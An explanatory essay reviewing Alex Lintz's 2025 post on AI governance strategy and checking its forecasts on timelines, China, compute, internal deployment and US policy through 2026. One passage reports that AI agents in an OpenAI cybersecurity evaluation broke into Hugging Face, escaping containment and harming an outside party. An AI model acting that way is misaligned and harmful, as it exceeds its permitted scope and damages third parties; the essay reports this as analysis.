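# Alex Lintz's "The Game Board has been Flipped": its argument, its critics and its record

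## What did Lintz argue in January 2025, and why then?

*The Game Board has been Flipped* is an essay on AI strategy that Alex Lintz posted on 28 January 2025 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people who worry about advanced AI debate what to do about it. Lintz wrote for people already working on AI governance, which covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that might steer how people build and use AI. He told them that seven recent developments had made many of their plans obsolete. The EA Forum version received 399 points from reader votes. On LessWrong, commenters spent much of the thread disputing his view of how soon powerful AI would arrive.

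Lintz was an independent AI governance researcher who had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and co-founded the AI Safety Communications Centre, according to his profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where he is an affiliate. Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, lists a $38,952 grant to him for "AI safety comms strategy & career transition support".

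Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Lintz gave no exact definition, and commenters argued over what should count. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in most important domains. "Timelines" are estimates of how long until AGI, and Lintz called them short if they were under about five years. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

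### The events of December 2024 and January 2025

Until 2024, developers had improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data. In September of that year, OpenAI previewed another approach with o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models tend to do better the longer they run, so their results depend on inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, as well as on training compute.

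On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1. It had already been tested by ARC Prize, an organisation that sets abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for language models. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored 5% on these puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. A later estimate put the cost per puzzle at roughly $4,560 for the higher score and $26 for the lower, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained o3 on part of the public practice set, and nobody had yet measured how much that helped. ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reported that o3 also scored 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems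 on which no other model had reached 10%.

In the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it (Lintz more loosely called it "open source"). In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the company claimed performance comparable to that of leading closed models for a training cost of $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. As DeepSeek pointed out, the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it tells us little about the cost of developing the ability to carry out a successful run. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives an estimate of $50–100 million for GPT-4, a model nearly two years older.

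DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's o1 preview. R1 was free, and *LLMs4All* puts it on a par with o1. DeepSeek also published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and simple rules scored each one for correctness and format. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the right answers. R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also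 grew longer during training, although the rules did not reward length.

Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025. The next day he joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House to launch Stargate, a company for building data centres, as Fierce Sensors reported. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and will begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The money was to be private, though Trump promised emergency declarations to help with construction, according to Fortune (2025). Lintz posted his essay a week after the launch.

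### The plans he thought out of date

One group of plans assumed that the United States was about two years ahead of China in AI. A country with that lead can slow down at a dangerous stage, work on safety, and resume before anyone catches up. Or it can use the lead to gain a decisive advantage and set terms for everyone else.

Other plans needed a federal government willing to regulate. Lintz thought many of his colleagues had tacitly expected another Democratic administration or had built their plans around one. He named national legislation modeled on SB 1047 as one of the plans undermined by the change in government. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Much proposed regulation also took effect only when a company released a model to the public. Other projects needed years, and his example was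 ASL-5 security, a very demanding tier on the scale that the AI company Anthropic uses to match safeguards to the dangers of its models.

### The seven developments

Lintz stated the older assumption himself in some cases; in others, such as the data centres, it is implicit in what he inferred.

| Development | Older assumption | What Lintz inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter timelines | AGI is far enough away for slow projects | Work should plausibly matter within a few years |
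| The Trump presidency | Washington carries on much as before | Policies and messages must appeal to Republicans |
| The o1 paradigm | Capability comes from larger training runs | Running a model for longer also buys capability |
| DeepSeek | The US is about two years ahead | The lead is a matter of months, and methods spread quickly |
| Data-centre spending | Several companies are serious contenders | OpenAI may pull away, and the government is joining the race |
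| Internal deployment | The public soon sees the best models | Outsiders will know less about the state of the art |
| Existential risk missing from mainstream debate | After ChatGPT the subject would stay in the news | Coverage takes deliberate effort |

Lintz's evidence for shorter timelines varied widely in quality. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said they expected AGI within three years, but both run companies that raise money on that expectation. Prediction markets pointed to about 2030. Lintz said they had not moved dramatically in recent months, and in a footnote he dated the large drop on the forecasting site Metaculus to after early 2023. The benchmark results were new and public, and they were his strongest evidence. He also reported that nearly everyone he knew with longer timelines had moved to under five years, but this is anecdotal evidence from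 one circle of people who read each other's work. He conceded the potential for groupthink, and one LessWrong commenter told him, "You're in an echo chamber."

His practical conclusion doesn't depend on all of this. He argued that someone who sees only a 30% chance of AGI within four years could still make that scenario a top priority, because it would come first and because preparing for it often sacrifices little if AGI arrives later. The argument relies heavily on the word "often", since a researcher who drops a ten-year project for a two-year one does give something up, and Lintz was recommending that kind of switch.

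Lintz thought that tweaking the old proposals would not be enough after the change of government, because they were written for officials and audiences who had just lost power. He left open whether Trump would take the risk seriously. He also saw an opportunity, because Trump might be better placed than a Democrat to make a binding treaty with China, on the model of Nixon's visit to Beijing.

Lintz argued from o1 that if running a model for longer gives better answers, those who can pay more get better AI, and ordinary people may lose access to the best of it. Lintz also thought a company with AGI might be able to afford only tens or hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers at once, rather than the millions people had imagined, which could somewhat slow takeoff, the passage from AGI to ASI. The $4,560 puzzles are an extreme example of these costs, though ARC Prize expected prices to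 fall fast.

He also concluded that a shortage of data would no longer hold back progress wherever answers are definitely right or wrong. R1-Zero bears him out on mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that this kind of training left the model limited at writing and open-ended questions, which is the boundary Lintz suspected. (His word for the technique, "self-play", was loose: R1-Zero improved against an answer-checker, where a self-play system improves against copies of itself.)

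Lintz treated DeepSeek mainly as evidence about the AI race. Several variants of the training method seemed to work about equally well, and DeepSeek had copied o1 within months, so no company or country looked able to keep an advantage in methods for long. He also suggested that AGI would require no brilliant insights. DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that a good team can quickly reproduce a result it knows to be possible. R1's open weights also gave both safety researchers and criminals access to a strong model. Lintz thought this could increase the chance of a warning shot, an incident serious enough to alert the public or governments without being a catastrophe.

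If methods spread freely, labs are left to compete over hardware, which is how Lintz could describe how little DeepSeek had spent and then treat Stargate as a possible decisive advantage for OpenAI. He noted in a footnote that Stargate's partners only intended to invest the money and had not yet secured it. A LessWrong commenter thought DeepSeek would slow the whole industry, since investors have little reason to fund an expensive model that a rival can copy and give away. Others replied that cheaper AI would raise demand enough to compensate.

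Lintz made a "small update" against compute governance, the steering of AI by controlling access to chips and data centres, for example through export controls. He thought AGI might arrive before the controls took effect and that China might already have enough chips. But he also held that more compute still produces a better model and that DeepSeek had itself named compute as a constraint. Both are reasons to value the controls more, and he left this tension unresolved.

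Lintz marked his point about internal deployment as more speculative. Internal deployment means that a company uses a model in its own work before releasing it, or instead of releasing it. He argued that companies had growing incentives to do this. A company might earn more by using a strong model than by selling access to it, and might prefer to use scarce chips to improve the next model. Investors were supplying so much money that revenue mattered less, and secrecy would become more valuable as governments joined the race. If so, rules that apply only at release would miss the most dangerous systems, and warning shots would become less likely. He had inferred from DeepSeek that warning shots would become more likely, and he did not say which effect he expected to be larger.

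These are reasons to expect a change, but they don't show that one had begun. Further down, however, Lintz wrote of "the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment" as if it already existed. One commenter doubted that there was such a trend. They estimated that about seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's initial training and its release, and between two and nine months for versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

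The last item on Lintz's list is that the big stories about DeepSeek and Stargate had prompted no major safety coverage in mainstream outlets. He gave no count of articles, so this is his impression. In 2023 many prominent people had signed a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, and for a while the subject seemed to have a permanent place in the news. Lintz added that the field had produced no prominent story of AI doom for a general audience since *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* "back in 2013". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2017, so the gap was a little over seven years rather than about twelve.

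### How the parts combine

Most of these changes would leave a fallback if they happened alone, but Lintz argued that the fallbacks were failing together. If AGI is near but the United States is two years ahead, it can stop and work on safety. If the lead is short but AGI is decades away, governments have time to negotiate and slow projects can finish. If regulators and outside researchers can see the newest systems, they may raise the alarm even when time is short. Lintz also assumed that China would be able to steal American models, in which case even a real lead might not last.

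Lintz therefore wrote of "crunch time" and told readers to re-examine their theory of change, the account of how their work is supposed to achieve its aim. He also concluded that an international agreement was needed, because if no country can count on winning alone and then imposing limits on the rest, the countries in the race have to agree on limits together. He called such an agreement "far more important than we'd thought" and said he did not know whether recent events had made one more or less likely.

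Lintz was more confident in some parts of the essay than in others. Near the top he wrote that the developments were "enough to render many existing AI governance strategies obsolete". But he headed his lists of inferences "Tentative implications", said he expected many of his views to shift, and called his thoughts on what to do next far more speculative than the rest.

Some of the argument would hold even if AGI were decades away. A plan that relies on a two-year lead fails if the lead is only a few months. R1 is direct evidence about the size of the lead, but it is incomplete because R1 matched o1 when OpenAI had already shown o3, and Lintz acknowledged that American companies keep their best work private. Proposals written for a Democratic administration had poor prospects until at least the next elections, regardless of progress in AI. The advice to discount multi-year projects, however,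 depends on short timelines, and this is where Lintz relied most on what the people around him had come to believe.

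## Were its forecasts about AI progress, China and the leading companies right?

None of the AGI forecasts that Lintz cited has reached its deadline. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei expected AGI within three years, by early 2028, but nobody set a definition of AGI that would settle whether they were right. For now, the useful check is how and why forecasters have changed their predictions since January 2025.

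### AGI timelines

Forecasts of AGI on the prediction sites moved later after Lintz wrote, then returned to about where they had been. He put both Metaculus and Manifold at roughly 2030. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of the two sites, reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds of AGI before 2028, so he may have understated his case. On Metaculus, the median answer to the question that Anthony (2020) posed in *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to June 2033 by the end of October 2025. A year later it was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The later forecasts in 2025 would have confused anyone who read Lintz's post as describing a steady move towards shorter timelines. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dates the return to shorter timelines to December 2025, when programmers found that Anthropic's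 Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own.

Lintz also cited Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts. Her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was six to eight years away, or 2031 to 2033. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year ahead, and in March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. In November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, well before 2031. She presented this as an implication of the trend, not as a new median.

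She was prompted by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit that tests AI systems estimated how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. METR's central guess was that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts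 at virtually every task before 2028, which is close to what Altman and Amodei predicted. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

Others are more cautious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before the METR report, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%, up from about 15%. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards short timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research. He thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

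Cotra, Davidson and Lifland's group were all reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. The report is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The "within three years" forecast can't be judged yet, though it is much more credible than it was in late 2025.

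### The Takeoff Speeds update

A formal model gave Lintz some support about three weeks after he posted. Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, from 2023, estimates when AI will be able to do every task in the economy. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since 2022. The date depends mainly on how much effective compute full automation needs and how fast developers are increasing it. Davidson originally set these at 10^36 operations and growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which gave a date of around 2040.

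The February 2025 update changed both inputs. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. The update also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation to about 2 × 10^32 operations. It assumed that the AI of 2024, at roughly 10^27 operations, could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and it kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase.

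At twelvefold annual growth, going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32 takes about five years, or until about 2030. Reaching the old target of 10^36 at the same rate takes a little over eight years. The full model, which also counts AI's help with research, gave late 2028 with both changes. The headline figure of 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios.

The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5% is close to a guess. Lintz also commented on a draft of the update, so it is not wholly independent of his circle. The update's fastest scenario had AI doing every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. Its central scenario expected AI's help to leave the overall pace of progress almost unchanged through 2026 and 2027, which was too slow if METR is right about Anthropic.

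### Checkable answers and long tasks

Lintz's boldest technical claim was that the path to superhuman performance was now clear in any domain with definite correct answers. His evidence was mostly o3's scores, including 25% on the FrontierMath problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that less than two years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that no mathematician had been able to prove. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and guided the approach for much of the way. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the problem belongs to the kind of domain Lintz described.

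He was less sure about work without clear answers, and that doubt has held up too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest capability tests, which include tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

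He also wrote that long tasks "have not been solved". The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Wiblin reports that this horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that, and that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

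The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so some of the early growth required little gain in ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, and most of the growth since Lintz's post has been in that range.

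A 50% success rate also averages over uneven results. By METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, models always complete about a third of the tasks at their horizon, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle group. Lintz's remark was right when he made it, but it now needs qualifying because AI does finish long software tasks when the goal is clear and the result is easy to check.

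Lintz's expectation that the best AI would become hard to afford is less well supported. Wiblin says one lesson of 2026 is that running models for longer helped less than people had believed.

### China, open models and chips

Lintz's estimate that China was 3 to 12 months behind the United States is his clearest success. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August forecast from Lifland's group, cites a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines some 40 benchmarks into one score. The group suspected that the real gap was larger, because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and they thought China still had no equivalent four months later. But their larger figure, around six months, is also within Lintz's range.

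Open-weight releases also continued, at least in China. Artzi (2026) wrote in July, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, that the latest Chinese open models seemed to have closed much of the gap, though he warned that public benchmarks had become a very poor measure. Lintz had named DeepSeek and, "to a lesser extent", Meta as companies that might release open models all the way to AGI, but by 2026 the open-model companies worrying American labs were Chinese.

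Lintz had left open whether China would overtake a slower America or follow close behind. That depends partly on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Artzi points out that if the disputed accusations of distillation are true, the open models depend largely on research that closed companies paid for. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close to the leader but would find it hard to move ahead on its own.

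One LessWrong commenter argued that DeepSeek's efficiency was less remarkable than it looked. They estimated that V3 was about fifteen times more efficient in training compute than GPT-4o, and called this "somewhat on trend" given Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves fourfold a year. They reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a little over half a year before V3, was already at least four times more efficient than GPT-4o.

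The commenter's arithmetic doesn't quite work. A fourfold gain per year is a twofold gain in half a year, so the trend would raise Sonnet's fourfold gain to about eightfold, and reaching sixteenfold would take a full year. Measured from GPT-4o, a fifteenfold gain is almost two years of progress (4^1.95 ≈ 15), but V3 appeared only about seven months later. DeepSeek was on trend only if Sonnet's gain was closer to eightfold than fourfold, which the wording "at least" allows. The commenter argued more convincingly that the rest of the industry would have found most of DeepSeek's improvements by 2028 anyway, so their lasting effect would be small.

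Lintz worried that export controls might not have time to take effect, and the US government later loosened them. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI, and in January 2026 the government began to consider licences case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

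It stopped in November. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason, but Washington had issued new export rules the day before. Later that month Nvidia also halted AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of press reports. *The Wire* also cites Bloomberg's finding that some of Nvidia's newest chips, which the US had never approved for China, were running in at least two data centres with links to a company now on a US blacklist.

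So the record is a poor test of what strict controls would have done. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's AI compute, but acknowledges that the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, China has stayed within months of the frontier on that share, which fits Lintz's view that a follower can do a lot with little compute. It is still unknown whether that much compute is enough to reach AGI.

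### Investors, Stargate and OpenAI's rivals

The commenter who thought cheap imitation would scare off investors argued that tenfold price cuts had barely changed how much people used AI, so further cuts would only start a price war among interchangeable products. Those who disagreed expected lower prices to raise total use.

Spending has run counter to the pessimist's expectations. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at perhaps $600 billion in 2026. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, whereas a price war would have pushed it down. The cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025, although old chips normally get cheaper.

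The pessimist was right on one point, that "the bottleneck is and always has been quality". Demand took off when agents became good enough to trust with real projects, so falling prices explain only part of the growth. Investors have not been paid back yet. Wiblin estimates that this year's data centres will need to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return, far more than the industry was making.

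Lintz worried that Stargate's money might give OpenAI a decisive advantage. He wrote that OpenAI and its partners intended to invest $100 billion in 2025, though OpenAI's own announcement was less definite. However much Stargate spent that year, OpenAI did not get far ahead of its rivals. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

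Revenue also shows that Anthropic is not a minor competitor. Its annualized revenue was $47 billion in May, by Wiblin's account. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The two companies count sales through partners differently, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

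Lintz became only "a little" more pessimistic about Anthropic's prospects, and only "to the extent compute is most of what's needed", but this was still a change in the wrong direction. Lintz was wrong partly because the essay treated Stargate as exceptional, when the whole industry was about to spend on a similar scale.

### Internal deployment and warning shots

The commenter who doubted that companies were keeping models to themselves for longer had counted past delays of two to nine months. In the most prominent case since then, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. On 9 June Anthropic launched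 Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The public therefore waited about two months for something comparable, no longer than the delays the commenter had listed. The length of the delay gives little support to Lintz's forecast of a growing trend. His list of motives also left out Anthropic's reason, the danger of misuse.

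The same commenter also pointed out that the gap between what companies have and what the public sees will widen if AI speeds up research, even if the delays stay the same. At twice the old pace, a seven-month delay hides as much progress as fourteen months used to. This point now looks more important than the length of the delays, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the widening has begun. METR's report also bears out Lintz's expectation that secrecy would grow and outsiders would know less. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so even readers of an independent investigation have to take much of it on trust.

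An incident in July 2026 challenged Lintz's inference that internal use would make warning shots less likely. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR describes the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Artzi, the break-in helped make the debate over open models more urgent.

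The break-in began inside a company, before any customer was involved, and still damaged an outsider. Lintz had assumed that a model kept inside a company can't cause a public incident. That is true only if the company can contain the model, and relying on containment is risky when testing a model's hacking ability. One case can't show whether warning shots have become more or less frequent overall, but this one shows that keeping a model internal doesn't always keep its failures out of sight.

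## Did it read the politics and the public debate correctly?

Lintz made no prediction about whether Trump would take AI risk seriously, because he saw "signs on both sides": Trump was promoting Stargate but also threatening tariffs on Taiwanese chips. Lintz left out a clearer sign from eight days earlier, when Trump, on his first day in office, revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

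### From deregulation to case-by-case control

The administration continued in that direction for most of 2025. On 23 January Trump ordered agencies to undo policies that hindered American dominance in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which was mostly about building faster but also included federal tests of frontier models for national security risks among its recommendations.

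Republicans in Washington also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again, unsuccessfully, with the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. The order couldn't repeal state laws, so they stood unless a court struck them down.

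The change came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes this as 30 days before public release, but the period in the order precedes the release to partners, which may come before the public release.

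Participation was voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), the White House posted that day that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Under one clause of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement. That clause limits only its own section, and the government had other powers.

It used one of them ten days later, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company responded by switching the models off for everyone. The government did not publish the directive (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would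 first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic had Fable 5 back online by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), both called this a de facto licensing regime. The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In September a coalition asked for its release, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

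On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a presidential order of the same day told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The accord's name is therefore not evidence that officials fear ASI.

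Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord had no dates until December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed that by 31 December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

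So the administration did come to take a risk from AI seriously, but mainly a different risk from the one Lintz had in mind. The test in the June order measures hacking ability, so it would not catch a model that was poor at hacking but inclined to deceive its developers. The accord's safety teams and auditors could look for a wider range of risks, but the companies mostly decide how wide.

### Who persuaded whom

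Lintz thought there was a "reasonable chance" of convincing Trump or other influential people that existential risk deserved attention. Reporting on the June order attributes it mostly to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April. Anthropic had said the model could cause a "reckoning" in cybersecurity, and that warning got its executives meetings with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, according to RedState's *Musk and Sacks Fought It. Trump Signed the AI Order Anyway* (2026). WIRED also traces the order to officials' fear that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could help someone attack critical infrastructure.

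Trump nearly didn't sign the executive order. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, and the White House had already invited AI executives to the signing ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft overnight and Trump cancelled the ceremony, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Sixteen months earlier, Lintz had written that Musk was apparently doing little about existential risk from inside Trump's circle but might still be worth approaching. Musk instead helped to block the only federal measure on offer.

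According to WIRED, Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the White House that it couldn't put the matter off forever, because their models were getting more powerful.

None of these accounts credits campaigners from the AI safety community Lintz belongs to. That community overlaps with Anthropic, since many people in it work for the company and the company's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. But officials were responding to a dangerous ability that AI already had. Arguments about future AI seem to have counted for less, and Sacks saw the link with "doomers" as a reason to reject the draft.

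Lintz's narrower claim, that policy needed rebuilding to appeal to Republicans, looks right. The order that survived was voluntary, focused on cybersecurity and staying ahead of China, and opened by condemning "overly burdensome regulation". He was less right that "there's nothing partisan about preventing existential risk". Republicans fought each other over the order, so the dispute was not partisan in the ordinary sense, but one faction had clearly come to see preventing existential risk as an opponent's cause.

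There is good reason to be careful with claims about what the White House thinks. *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions* (tlevin, 2025), which appeared two weeks after Lintz's post and links to it, makes the general argument. Suppose Alice works on AI policy and says that a powerful institution agrees with her more than you would expect. She may know things you don't. But the people she knows there are a poor sample, because they probably resemble her, or she may have persuaded them herself. They also benefit if she thinks they are on her side, because she is then more likely to help them than to obstruct them. And Alice benefits if people believe her, because donors and recruits prefer a cause that is making progress.

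If Bob shares Alice's view but says the institution disagrees with them, fewer of these biases apply. He might still be protecting an earlier prediction, or trying to win over the institution's rivals by distancing himself from it. tlevin therefore advised discounting both claims, but Alice's more. One commenter added that the average view inside an institution may matter much less than the views of the few people who make its decisions.

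Lintz does fairly well on this point. He admitted that his community had "few, if any, allies close to the administration", and his evidence for hope was what Trump had said in public, including in an interview with the YouTuber Logan Paul. The warning applies more to the reporting from June 2026. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source for the claim that Sacks won the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary. WIRED, also relying on unnamed people, calls the order a victory for Wiles in spite of Sacks. Both accounts could be true, since Wiles got an order and Sacks got a weaker one, but each makes one of the participants look good.

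### Congress, the states and Europe

Lintz was right to expect little from attempts to pass something like SB 1047 nationally. In September 2026, Congress was still considering how to regulate frontier AI.

The states did more. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed a lighter successor, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law contains SB 1047's more demanding requirements, such as keeping the ability to shut a model down.

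Lintz barely discussed the states, although these laws do part of what he thought necessary. He wanted rules to cover unreleased models and thought reporting and whistleblowing rules could become more important. SB 53 addresses both, and it exists because the Senate voted down the ban on enforcing state laws.

He also listed working with the EU and the UK among the things less likely to succeed, because he thought Trump would not copy European rules and Europe was already weakening its own for fear of retaliation. Some evidence supports the second reason. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. But fear of Trump is only one possible explanation, because European companies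 were also asking for delays.

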